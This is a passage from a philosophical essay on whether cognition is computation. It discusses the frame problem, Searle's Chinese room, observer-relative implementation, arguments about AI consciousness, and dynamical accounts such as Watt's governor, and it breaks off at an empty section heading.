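The theorem about Dr. Ingenia still holds, because Hirahara's result does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hirahara mentions a related result that did use it, Rahul Ilango's 2021 proof that it is hard to find the smallest formula for a given function, and that argument has lost its support. Arguments that some theory of cognition must take exponential time have lost their support too. NP-hardness shows only that no polynomial-time method exists if P differs from NP, and people usually relied on the hypothesis to conclude that exponential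 time was needed. Anyone who says that a mental task would need "astronomical" resources now has to give a lower bound for tasks of realistic size.

The refutation should also make people slightly less sure that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, the hypothesis would be false, so refuting it rules out only possibilities in which P and NP differ. The change should be small for anyone who already had strong reasons to think they differ.

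### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. Suppose a robot uses logic to work out what its actions do. If it paints a door red, it needs to know that the door's color has changed, but also that the table has not moved and the lights are still on. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 statements about what stays the same. Logicians later found compact ways to state that a fact persists unless something on a list of causes changes it. This largely solves the original problem, provided that someone can supply the list.

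Fodor worried more broadly that almost anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to almost anything else, and that relevance depends on the rest of what the person believes and plans. In one of his examples, the news that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. A Turing machine responds only to the symbols in front of it, and nothing in a sentence about wind marks it as important. Fodor had done much to promote the idea that thinking is computation, but he came to doubt that it explains how people judge relevance.

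Fodor's argument is that going through all of a person's beliefs would take too much computation. It is not an argument that relevance is uncomputable, because a programmer could give the machine all of those beliefs as input. Guerzhoy therefore classifies it as an argument about complexity, and a tentative one, since Fodor does not claim that people always solve the frame problem exactly.

How long the computation takes depends on what the machine has to check. If someone has a million beliefs and a computer can make a billion comparisons a second, comparing a new fact with each belief would take a millisecond. Comparing it with every pair of beliefs would take about eight minutes, and with every combination, longer than anyone could wait. So even if anything might be relevant, the problem is intractable only if one has to consider all the combinations. People clearly don't do this, because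 they often overlook connections, and scientists can take decades to notice that two familiar facts bear on each other.

Even a million checks may be too many for a brain that has to respond in a fraction of a second. Ladha and colleagues mention property testing, a field of computer science that studies this situation and whose specialists regard even reading the whole input as infeasible. The connectionist networks described earlier offer another solution, because a cue can activate related memories without a search through all of them.

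Transformers can let the whole of a long text influence each step with a manageable amount of computation, whereas Fodor worried that this kind of sensitivity to context would require far too much. Each layer scores how relevant the tokens are to one another, which takes at most about n² comparisons for a text of n tokens. For 100,000 tokens that is ten billion, which modern hardware can handle. The scores are not always good, and models still sometimes give the stock answer to a familiar puzzle when someone has changed a crucial detail. A text also doesn't contain everything a person knows.

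### Can relevance be formalised?

In 2024 Johannes Jaeger, Anna Riedl, Djedovic, John Vervaeke and Denis Walsh argued, more radically, that picking out what is relevant cannot be fully formalised, however much computing power is available. In their view, an algorithm needs an already defined problem, and an organism must first turn a vague predicament into one. Saariluoma and Rauterberg had reached a similar conclusion in *Turing's Error-revised* (2016). They argued that mathematics can't justify selecting some elements of a set over others, and so it can't express relevance.

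Faster hardware could help with a problem if every input has a right answer but finding it takes too long. It would not help if the problem is not well defined, because then some inputs have no settled right answer, so there is no function for a Turing machine to compute or fail to compute. "What should I do with my life?" may be such a problem.

Saariluoma and Rauterberg confuse justifying a selection with expressing it. Mathematics cannot determine what people should care about, but it can define what is relevant to a goal they already have. Suppose a traveller wants to reach Chicago quickly. Driving takes four hours. Sailing takes two hours with wind and ten without, and the chance of wind is 60%. Sailing would take 5.2 hours on average, so without a forecast the traveller should drive. With a reliable forecast, the traveller would sail on windy days and drive on the others, for an average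 of 2.8 hours. The forecast is relevant because it saves 1.2 hours on average. The price of tea is irrelevant because knowing it would save no time.

Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the example assumes the hard part is already done. Somebody has already decided that there are two ways to travel, that time is what matters, and that wind affects it. In real life, people aren't given such a list. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that decision theory fully explains relevance.

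A task can be ill-defined even when the process that deals with it is a definite computation. "Write a moving poem" has no single correct answer, yet a program that responds to the request follows exact rules at every step, and readers can decide whether they like the result. So the vagueness of life's problems does not show that people deal with them without computing.

Organisms and programs can respond to what is relevant without first deciding what is relevant. A critic might say that defining a problem requires deciding what to include, which is itself a problem about relevance, and so on forever. If this regress were real, it would stop organisms as well. A bacterium avoids it because its receptors respond to sugar but not to most other chemicals, without anything in the cell having decided that they should. A program can avoid it in a similar way. Training adjusts a neural network's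 weights so that some inputs affect its output more than others, without anyone first giving it a definition of relevance.

Chess no longer seems like good evidence that machines lack this kind of selectivity. Saariluoma and Rauterberg note that people normally study about fifty positions in ten minutes, while the program Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching enormous numbers of them. Later programs learned which moves were worth examining by playing against themselves, and needed to search far fewer positions than Deep Blue. Chess has fixed rules, so it does not test the stronger claim. Freelance work is a better test because clients leave a lot unstated. The best AI agent now completes about two-fifths of the projects in one index to a professional standard.

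Jaeger and colleagues could answer that such programs get their sense of relevance from the people who wrote their training data, whereas an organism's comes from its need to keep itself alive. That difference may be important, but it concerns where goals come from, and a goal can guide a computation whatever its origin. They also cannot easily show that relevance is uncomputable in the way that the halting problem is. They would need to identify a definite function that organisms compute and Turing machines cannot, but their main claim is that relevance is not a definite function.

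## Whether running a program amounts to understanding or experience

Even if a program could judge what is relevant as well and as quickly as any person, John Searle would still deny that it understood anything. His objection concerns the kind of process computing is, so showing that a task is computable, or that it takes little computation, doesn't answer it.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 Searle imagined himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rules to work out, purely from the shapes of the characters, which ones to pass back. His replies are so good that the people outside think someone in the room speaks Chinese. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand the questions or his replies.

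Ten years later, Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, summed up the argument, which runs:

1. A program consists of formal rules, which deal with symbols only by their shape.
2. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Formal rules are not the same as meaning, and are not enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle considers step 3 a simple logical truth, but only half of it is. Rules about shapes are obviously not the same as meanings. He and the computationalists disagree about whether following enough of these rules could *produce* meaning, so the argument depends on whether the room shows that it can't.

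According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system understands Chinese. After all, nobody expects a single neuron to understand anything. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle finds it absurd that anything in him other than the English speaker could understand Chinese, but this answer doesn't rule it out. If someone asked him in Chinese for his favourite film, he might name one he had never heard of and be unable to say in English what he had just said. His head would seem to contain two sets of opinions, and questioning the English speaker would not reveal whether anything else in there understood Chinese.

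Searle's room is also hard to imagine accurately. A language model with 50 billion weights does roughly 100 billion arithmetic operations for each token it produces. At one operation a second, Searle would need about 3,200 years per token. Our intuitions about a man sorting slips of paper are poor evidence about a process on that scale, though this doesn't show that the system understands.

According to the robot reply, the room lacks contact with the world. If the program controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols could be about the things the robot saw and touched. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Searle's response that this reply concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. Besides, a camera would only give the man inside more symbols. He wouldn't know that they came from a camera, or that the symbols he produced moved the robot's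 legs.

People who give the robot reply abandon the claim that a program is enough by itself, but they can still hold that the right program in the right body is enough. The man's ignorance is not a good objection to that. A neuron in the visual cortex doesn't know that its signals come from the eyes, but those signals help a person see a dog. If a symbol's meaning depends on what reliably causes it and what it leads the robot to do, the man inside is no better placed to judge its meaning than the neuron is.

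### Computing as something in the eye of the beholder

In the Chinese room argument, Searle granted that a computer at least manipulates symbols. By 1990 he thought he had been wrong to grant even that, because nothing in physics makes a state of a machine a 0 or a 1. Ned Block had described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested a Turing machine made of trained pigeons. Computationalists like these examples because they show that the material doesn't matter, but Searle thought the examples should worry them.

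Searle argued that anything can count as a computer on the textbook definition, which requires only states that someone could treat as 0s and 1s. He concluded that, on this definition, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. Carburettors are different because they have to produce a certain physical effect, so they can be made of brass or steel but not of just anything.

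He accepted that a stricter definition of computing would probably exclude the wall. But he thought that computing would still depend on an observer, as being a chair does. A rock might be shaped like a chair, but it doesn't function as a chair until someone uses or regards it as one. Similarly, a pattern in the brain might match a program, but it would be a computation only for someone who interpreted it as one. A computer's user can do this, but a brain has no user, and if we imagine a little one inside it, we have to explain how *that* user understands anything.

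This suggests an argument against computational theories of experience. Whether a person is in pain doesn't depend on how anyone describes their brain. If whether the brain is computing does depend on how someone describes it, then being in pain can't be a matter of computing. The argument is valid, so computationalists have to show that computing doesn't depend on anyone's description.

### Putnam's rock

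Hilary Putnam had been a leading advocate of comparing mental states to the states of a machine. In 1988 he turned against the comparison and tried to prove that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and no tape.

Take an automaton that simply alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings constantly affect it. We can call its states at six successive seconds r₁ to r₆:

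| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | r₅ | r₆ |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B |

We can define "A" as being in r₁, r₃ or r₅, and "B" as being in r₂, r₄ or r₆. The rock then alternates between A and B, just as the automaton does. The laws of physics also explain why A led to B each time, since they took the rock from r₁ to r₂ and so on. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, over any finite period.

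Putnam argued that, for automata with inputs and outputs, anything with the right outward behaviour would count as having the right inner states. Functionalism would then be no different from behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just behaving in certain ways.

Something has clearly gone wrong, because nobody could use the rock to find out what the automaton does. We had to know the sequence A, B, A, B before we could choose the labels.

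### One gate, two functions

Bishop and Nasuto give an example that is harder to dismiss. A logic gate has two inputs and one output, and it outputs 5 volts only if both inputs are 5 volts. The last two columns show what the gate computes if we treat 5 volts as "true" (T) and 0 volts as "false" (F), and what it computes if we swap the labels.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | 5 V is true | 0 V is true |
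|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | F, F gives F | T, T gives T |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | F, T gives F | T, F gives T |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | T, F gives F | F, T gives T |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | T, T gives T | F, F gives F |

If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", it computes OR, because the output is true when at least one input is. Unlike the labels for the rock, both labellings work for every possible input, so nobody needs to know the inputs in advance. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what a device computes always depends partly on an observer's choice of labels.

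They acknowledge that larger circuits leave less room for choice. Swapping the labels sometimes doesn't change what a circuit computes. A full adder is a standard circuit that adds three binary digits and gives a two-digit total. If its inputs are 5, 5 and 0 volts, its outputs are 5 volts and then 0 volts. If 5 volts stands for 1, this means 1 + 1 + 0 = 10, which is two in binary. If 0 volts stands for 1, it means 0 + 0 + 1 = 01, which is one. Both sums are correct, and the same is true for the other seven combinations of inputs. Swapping the labels makes each AND gate in the circuit count as an OR gate, and each OR gate as an AND gate, but the circuit still adds.

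Even so, the circuit doesn't determine what its numbers stand for. Suppose a larger adder takes 3 and 4 and gives 7. Someone could read each number as an exponent of 2, and then the circuit has multiplied 8 by 16 to get 128, because 2³ × 2⁴ = 2⁷. Slide rules multiply in much the same way, by adding lengths.

### What it takes to carry out a computation

David Chalmers answered Putnam in the 1990s by arguing that, for a physical system to implement an automaton, the mapping between their states must cover what *would* happen in other circumstances as well as what does happen. Putnam's rock fails this test. If the sun had warmed it a little more, it would have been in some state other than r₂, and the definitions of A and B don't cover that state.

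Chalmers realised that this was not quite enough, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings could still implement every automaton without inputs. He therefore also required the automaton's state to have parts, each matching a separate part of the object. Suppose an automaton has ten parts that can each be on or off, giving it 1,024 possible states. To map it onto an object, we choose only 20 labels, "on" and "off" for each part. But the mapping holds only if every part would do the right thing next from every possible state, which makes 10,240 conditions. A suitable chip could meet them all, but a rock almost certainly couldn't.

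The logic gate passes under both labellings. Chalmers accepts that an object can carry out several computations and denies only that it carries out all of them. But his account leaves open what counts as a part. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth describes Derek Shiller's worry that a bucket of water could briefly match the organisation of a brain if someone divided the water up in the right way. Shiller would rule this out by requiring each part to play its role through its own causal powers. He argues that current neural networks also fail such requirements, so a stricter definition may not help those who think AI could be conscious.

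Bishop raised a different problem for Chalmers in 2002. In his thought experiment, a robot has an experience while running a program on a known series of inputs. Engineers then remove every instruction that the program does not use during that run. By Chalmers's standard, the robot now implements a much simpler program. If experience depends on the program, the robot's experience could change or disappear, even though its circuits still do exactly the same thing on those inputs.

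A computationalist can reply that the two robots differ physically, since one has parts that the other lacks. They do, but it would be strange if parts that do nothing made the difference between pain and no feeling at all. The problem seems serious to me only for experience, since nobody objects to saying that a calculator with missing instructions has lost the ability to add.

The mechanistic account, which Piccinini and the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski defend, relies on function instead. On this view, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform certain physical states by a rule that depends only on differences between those states. This function comes from a designer or, in organisms, from natural selection, so rocks don't have one. Mechanists can say that the gate has a single function, to output 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts. People can call this function "AND"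 or "OR", but the gate performs it whether or not anyone names it.

Bishop and Nasuto object that evolution can give a mechanism a function without determining which physical differences count as different states. For example, the philosopher Oron Shagrir describes a gate with three voltage levels. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The gate computes AND if only high counts as 1, but OR if medium also counts as 1.

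Nothing inside the gate favours either grouping, but the rest of the circuit may. The gate serves as an AND gate for a component that switches on only at the high voltage, and as an OR gate for one that also switches on at the medium voltage. A gate connected to both kinds of component does both jobs. These facts about the wiring don't depend on an observer, so mechanists can avoid an arbitrary choice by considering the rest of the circuit. They don't claim to explain why a number in an adder means 3 rather than 8, because their theory is about computing, not meaning.

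### Does computing need an interpreter?

Pineda argues that computing always involves an interpreter because there is no computation without representation, and no representation without interpretation. He defines a representation as marks on a physical medium that someone interprets as mental content, which makes the second premise true by definition but not the first. Mechanists think a device can compute without representing anything, and Pineda's definition doesn't show that they are wrong.

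His use of the word "computing" also has odd results. He regards autopilots and the processors in modern cars as control machinery, which doesn't transform representations. A chip would therefore be computing on an engineer's desk, where somebody reads its output, but would stop computing once it was installed in a braking system. Yet it would run the same program in both places, and an engineer investigating a brake failure would look for the same bug.

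A definition can't show that machines lack understanding. Suppose we reserve "computing" for Pineda's sense of the word and use "processing" for what the machine does without an interpreter. Computationalists could then say that brains understand because of the processing they do. This claim is consistent with Pineda's premise and with his own idea of natural computing, in which one agent both transforms and interprets representations. To rule it out, he would need to show that no mechanism can interpret anything, and his main support for that is the Chinese room argument.

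### Lerchner's argument about consciousness

Eric Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* argues that we don't know whether AI systems can be conscious, and won't know before people have built thousands or millions of disputed cases. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, thinks we needn't wait for a theory of consciousness, because a proper account of computation is enough to show that no program could produce experience. Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind, argues as follows:

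1. A physical system carries out a computation when we can map its physical states onto abstract ones, so that each physical change matches a step of the computation.
2. Voltages vary continuously. A circuit may settle into stable states, but an agent has to turn these into a finite alphabet, for instance by counting both 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same symbol. Lerchner calls this agent the "mapmaker".
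3. The abstract states are concepts in the mapmaker's mind. An agent forms a concept such as "red" by experiencing many red things and extracting what they have in common.
4. Computation therefore requires concepts, and concepts require experience.
5. So computation can't be what produces experience in the first place.

Lerchner adds a causal argument. A switch in a computer flips because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would flip the same way if the symbol it carried meant nothing. But experiences have effects, such as making people say that they are in pain. He concludes that a program can simulate an experience but can't "instantiate" one, meaning actually have it.

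The abstraction fallacy is the mistake of treating a description of a process as if it were the process. Lerchner thinks that giving a computer a body wouldn't make it conscious, because its sensors would turn heat or light into numbers before the program received them. He allows that a machine could be conscious, but thinks its experience would come from its physical make-up and not from its program.

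Step 2 is doubtful for the same reason as Searle's claim about observers. The next transistor in a circuit responds to 2.0 and 2.1 volts in the same way. Engineers designed it to do so, but it would continue to do so without them. Lerchner distinguishes a circuit that settles into stable states from an agent who names those states, but computationalists need only the circuit for their argument. Ryota Kanai, quoted by Bishop and Nasuto, similarly says that a mechanism, unlike a map, doesn't need a mapmaker.

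Step 3 assumes much of what Lerchner wants to prove. A LessWrong post, *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, quotes Alex Bogdan's complaint that Lerchner "risks deciding the issue by definition". If having a concept requires having experiences, then a program without experiences has no concepts, however well it sorts and reasons about colours. But we would still have to find out whether the program has experiences.

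Without these two steps, the rest of the argument depends on confusing a concept with the thing it describes. People needed minds to form the concept of digestion, but stomachs digested food long before anyone had that concept. Brains could likewise have been computing before anyone could describe computation.

The argument about causes applies to brains too. A neuron fires because the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, not because something hurts. Lerchner could say that pain is a certain physical process in the brain, and so has that process's effects. But a computationalist can likewise say that pain in a machine would be the electrical process that carries out the right computation, and so would have that process's effects.

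Lerchner also concludes too much when he offers the reassurance that highly capable AI will remain a "non-sentient tool". He says that if a robot had experiences, they would have to be due to the material of its chip, whatever program it ran. But different programs produce different electrical activity in the same chip. A brain in dreamless sleep is made of the same material as a brain that is awake, but its activity differs. So even if experience depends on physical processes and not on abstract descriptions, software could still affect whether a machine has experiences.

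### Adding metabolism

Bishop and Nasuto find earlier versions of most of Lerchner's ideas, and add their own view, "metabolic physicalism", which holds that consciousness depends on the way organisms continually rebuild and repair themselves. They argue that what happens to an organism matters to it because it has to maintain itself in this way, so hunger is bad for the animal, whereas a low battery is a problem only for the robot's owner.

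They also try to answer the mechanists. If a brain and a chip can carry out the same computation, the computation must be a type that both belong to. They think someone still has to decide which systems belong to it, because types are abstract. But metabolism is also a type, since bacteria and whales both have it despite many differences in their chemistry. If having to classify things made computing depend on an observer, metabolism would depend on one too.

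Bishop and Nasuto might reply that they identify each *instance* of consciousness with a particular physical process, not consciousness in general with one type of process. A computationalist can agree, because each run of a program is also a particular physical process. The claim also doesn't help us judge new cases. They test whether a machine is conscious by asking if it contains the relevant physical process or only a model of it, and we can't apply that test without knowing which process is relevant.

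Bishop and Nasuto's experimental evidence is weak. Nasuto and colleagues built a robot controlled by living rat neurons in a dish, and it showed no sign of understanding or agency. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue is not enough for understanding or agency without a whole organism. But a small culture of neurons also lacks nearly all of a brain's functional organisation, so computationalists would have predicted the same result.

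They also describe *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that responds less and less to repeated taps because the taps chemically change its receptors. They say this chemistry is the learning itself, with no program involved. This is a good example of learning without a nervous system, but a mechanist could call the state of the receptors a simple memory. We also learn little about experience from it, unless we think a single cell has some.

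Ron Chrisley proposed more modestly that computing, though not enough for consciousness by itself, might be a necessary part of something that is. He compares it to driving a McLaren, which doesn't guarantee winning a Grand Prix but can be part of how someone wins. Bishop and Nasuto answer that the physical car wins the race and the label "McLaren" contributes nothing. But Chrisley wasn't crediting the label. The car wins partly because of how its parts work together, and a brain might likewise be conscious partly because of how its parts work together to compute.

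### Seth's biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more cautious. His biological naturalism is the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His arguments are meant to make computational theories of consciousness less plausible by showing how hard it is to separate what a brain does from what it is made of, but he says they don't disprove those theories.

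Engineers design computers so that the same program gives the same results on different machines, but brains evolved under no pressure to keep program and hardware separate. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, passes freely through cell membranes, so it can affect cells that have no direct connection to its source. Some of the neurons' electrical spikes seem to protect the cells from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. A chip that copied only the pattern of connections and spikes would leave out both effects.

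Seth also uses an idea from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who calls ordinary software "immortal" because it can outlast any machine that runs it. But machines have to use energy to keep their 0s and 1s distinct. Brains use very little energy, so Seth infers that any computing they do must be "mortal", or inseparable from the tissue that does it.

Given all this, an accurate copy of a brain would probably have to include a lot of chemistry, but that doesn't show that experience depends on the chemistry. A spike that protects a neuron from damage, for example, may be maintenance that a chip doesn't need. The argument from mortal computation has a similar gap, because a computer might do the same task as a brain in a way that uses more energy. The debate about gradually replacing neurons with chips also depends on whether experience needs the chemistry.

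Seth points out that a digital simulation of a continuous process is generally not exact. The inexactness would matter only if the simulation lost some detail that experience depends on. Brains don't repeat their own activity exactly either, and people stay conscious when they have a slight fever or drink a cup of coffee.

Researchers can investigate part of this question. Seth describes ways to measure whether a system's large-scale activity can be predicted from its past large-scale activity alone, or whether finer details improve the prediction. In a working computer, hardware details add nothing once we know the state of the program. If details below the level of spikes also added nothing in brains, Seth's case would be weaker. If chemical details kept improving the predictions, a program that ignored them would be a poor model of the brain. Neither result would settle which details matter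 for experience.

Seth's own account starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals. The most basic of these predictions concern the state of the body and help keep the organism alive. Seth thinks experience is built on these predictions, and that the drive to stay alive extends down to the metabolism of single cells.

This is an attractive account of why experience has so much to do with hunger, pain and emotion. But every creature that we are confident is conscious is alive, has neurons and, if computationalists are right, computes, so we can't tell from these creatures which feature is responsible for consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto cite Natesh Ganesh's version of this point against computational theories, but it is equally a problem for theories based on metabolism.

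### When a simulation is the real thing

Searle remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm won't leave anyone wet. Lerchner similarly points out that simulating photosynthesis produces no sugar. But simulated arithmetic, like that of the simulated clerk described earlier, gives real sums. Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth, add that digital currency is real currency, although a simulated tikka masala is not a real one.

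A simulation keeps the abstract structure of a process and discards the material. A simulated calculation is therefore still a calculation, but a simulated storm or curry isn't a real one, because storms and curries need particular materials. A good enough simulation of a brain would have experience if experience depends only on the structure of the brain's processing, but not if it depends on the brain's chemistry. The example of the storm therefore assumes that experience depends on material, as rain does, without giving a reason to believe it.

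Many cases fall in between. Lerchner notes that a mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones a living heart releases, so whether it is a complete substitute depends on which effects we care about. A simulated heart on a laptop pumps no blood, but a similar program connected to a pump can help keep a patient alive. A program's effects therefore depend partly on what it is connected to, as the robot reply suggested.

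Much of thinking seems more like calculation, which a program can actually do, than like rain, which it can only simulate. If a program correctly works out why a patient has a rash, the patient has a real diagnosis. A chess program makes real moves, which can beat a human opponent. The LessWrong post makes a similar point, that processing concepts just is thinking, though it treats inner experience as a separate question. Searle and Lerchner would deny that the program diagnoses anything, or even that a calculator adds, unless someone interprets the output. So the comparison with calculation depends on the earlier dispute about whether computing needs an observer. If the mechanists are right that it doesn't, as I have argued is likely for the wiring of a circuit, the comparison holds.

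It is harder to tell whether a simulation produces experience. Anyone can check that a laptop stays dry while it simulates a storm, and that a simulated calculator gives the right totals, but nobody has a similar check for whether a simulated brain is in pain.

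## Explaining the mind without computation

Someone who agrees with Searle that programs don't produce minds can still use programs to study minds. This is the first of Pineda's two choices, to give up the computing paradigm and keep computers only as modelling tools. Pineda writes that people who make this choice deny that a computing engine causes the mind. They then have to explain what does, and since the 1990s many have started with the example of a regulator for steam engines.

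### Modelling a process and computing

An astronomer's program for the Earth's orbit stores the planet's position and velocity as numbers. It calculates the Sun's pull, adjusts the velocity and then the position slightly, and repeats. The Earth does none of this. It has no stored position to look up, and a rounding error in the program doesn't change its course. To model a process on a computer, we need only a program whose states we can use to learn about the states of the process. On the mechanistic account described earlier, a process computes only if it belongs to a mechanism whose function is to transform states by a rule. The solar system has no function, so it doesn't compute its orbits.

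A neuron is a harder case. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described how a squid's nerve fibre fires:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is any current the experimenter injects. The other terms are currents of sodium, potassium and leaking ions. Each g is the largest conductance for one of these currents, and each E is the voltage at which that current would stop. m, h and n, which lie between 0 and 1, describe how far the sodium and potassium channels are open. A rise in voltage opens sodium channels, which raises the voltage further. Then the sodium channels shut, the slower potassium channels open, and the voltage drops. Huxley needed weeks to work through the equations with a hand-cranked calculator, but the nerve fires in a few thousandths of a second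 without solving any equations.

So far the neuron is like the planet. But a neuron is also part of an organ that controls behaviour, and other cells respond differently depending on whether it fires. It might therefore be computing something with its spikes, though not the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. We can't determine this from the equations, because they fit the cell equally well when it is alone in a dish.

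### Watt's governor

The best-known argument for explaining the mind without computation is in the philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1995 article, *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* It begins with a problem from the industrial revolution. A steam engine drives several looms through a flywheel. The weavers need a steady speed, but connecting another loom slows the engine and a rise in boiler pressure speeds it up, so something has to keep adjusting the valve that lets in steam.

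A programmer might divide the job into steps, and van Gelder wrote out a procedure of this kind:

1. Measure the flywheel's speed.
2. Compare it with the speed you want.
3. If they match, go back to step 1. Otherwise measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to turn the valve.
4. Turn the valve and go back to step 1.

James Watt's solution has no such steps. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve. As it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. The angle θ between the arms and the spindle obeys this equation:

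d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is the strength of gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r measures friction at the hinges. The first term describes how spinning throws the arms outwards, the second how gravity pulls them down, and the third how friction damps their swinging. When the arms are steady, the first two terms cancel, so cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 39° when the spindle turns 48 times a minute, and about 57° when it turns 57 times a minute.

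*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) gives the engine's own equation as Iω′ = P₁ − P. The engine's speed, ω, changes at a rate ω′ that depends on the difference between the turning force from the steam, P₁, and the resistance of the looms, P. I measures how hard it is to speed up or slow down the rotating parts. Since the arms control the valve, P₁ depends on θ, just as θ depends on ω. *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (Wheeler, 1993) calls this relation dynamical coupling, meaning that the state of each system continuously affects how the other changes.

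Van Gelder concludes that the governor controls the engine without computing anything. It doesn't measure first and calculate later, because everything happens at once. It also has to act at the right time, since a governor that closed the valve a minute late would be useless. In the theory of Turing machines, by contrast, only the order of the steps matters, not whether a microsecond or a year separates them.

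Van Gelder thinks cognition is more like the governor than like the procedure, because brains, bodies and surroundings also change continuously and affect each other as they change. When a fielder runs to catch a ball, for example, each step changes the fielder's view of the ball, and the changing view affects how the fielder runs. In van Gelder (1998), *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, he summed this up in the slogan that cognitive agents are dynamical systems and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis.

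As stated, the slogan is compatible with computationalism. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, and this includes a laptop, whose voltages obey differential equations. The hypothesis is interesting only if it adds that the equations best explain what people do, and that a description using symbols and steps would miss something. The governor shows that this kind of control is possible, but we need evidence about people to find out whether they work this way.

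### Whether the arm angle represents speed

Van Gelder also held that the governor contains no representations, meaning internal states that stand in for something else. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, disagrees. The valve can't respond directly to the flywheel's speed, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into an angle, which a linkage can use. The angle carries information about the speed, and the valve uses it for that reason. Bechtel thinks this is enough to make the angle a representation, and that anyone explaining the governor to a beginner would mention it first.

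Van Gelder had anticipated some of this. He pointed out that the angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily, and lags behind at other times. Bechtel replies that a representation can be late or wrong, just as a false alarm from a radiation detector still represents a leak. Van Gelder's main argument was that the angle and the speed constantly determine each other, a relation he considered too subtle for the notion of representation to capture. But a stand-in can affect what it stands for, as when a thermostat's reading changes the temperature of the room.

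Weinberger adds that the governor cannot hold the engine's speed constant, a complication most accounts overlook. A heavier load needs more steam, and the valve opens wider only if the arms hang lower, which happens only if the engine turns more slowly. The governor therefore matches the supply of steam to the work by letting the speed vary a little. Its arms both sense the speed and adjust the valve, whereas van Gelder's procedure gives those jobs to different parts.

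Bechtel seems right that the arm angle represents speed in this undemanding sense, but it doesn't follow that the governor computes. A column of mercury represents temperature without computing it, and the governor never transforms one string of symbols into another. Wheeler considers the reply that the governor performs an analog computation, since it relates speeds to valve settings by a mathematical function. He answers that if this is enough for computing, then that notion of computing is too weak to explain cognition. We can therefore give up the computing paradigm without giving up representations.

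### Brooks's robots and the enactive view

Rodney Brooks's robots seem to put this approach into practice. Jonathan Connell built one of them, Herbert, in Brooks's laboratory in the late 1980s to collect empty drink cans from desks. No part of Herbert had a plan of the whole job. One part drove the robot up to a can and stopped it there. The arm reached out when the wheels were still, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. The parts exchanged few messages and coordinated largely by responding to what happened in the world.

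Pineda says that in robots like these the computing engine was no longer meant to cause the behaviour and served only as a modelling tool. This can't be quite right about Herbert, which carried its own processors and would not have moved without them. Each processor followed a small table of states and responses. Brooks had shown that a robot can do useful work without a central model of its surroundings, an important result in 1990, but computation still helped cause the robot's behaviour.

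Enactivists go further, because they want to explain organisms, which nobody programs. *Strange (mental) machines*, by Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, describes a disagreement among enactivists. Traditional enactivists say that an organism has to keep itself alive, so it monitors its own condition, and things in its surroundings acquire meaning as good or bad for it. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues ask how a simple organism evaluates things this way. If it does so through blind physical changes, we can describe those changes as a mechanism with inputs and outputs, and it isn't clear how they give anything meaning. If it uses some further property, enactivists must explain where that property comes from.

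Radical enactivists such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that simple organisms evaluate anything. They hold that a fly's behaviour fits its surroundings because evolution shaped it, much as a tree's rings fit the weather of past years. This view avoids the problem but makes it harder to see how creatures with meanings developed from creatures without them.

The first of these difficulties is less serious than it looks for someone who only wants to reject computation. Organisms might regulate themselves by blind mechanisms that we can describe on a computer but that, like the governor, do not compute. The difficulty is serious for anyone who hoped that rejecting computation would itself explain meaning.

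### How a simulated creature learns

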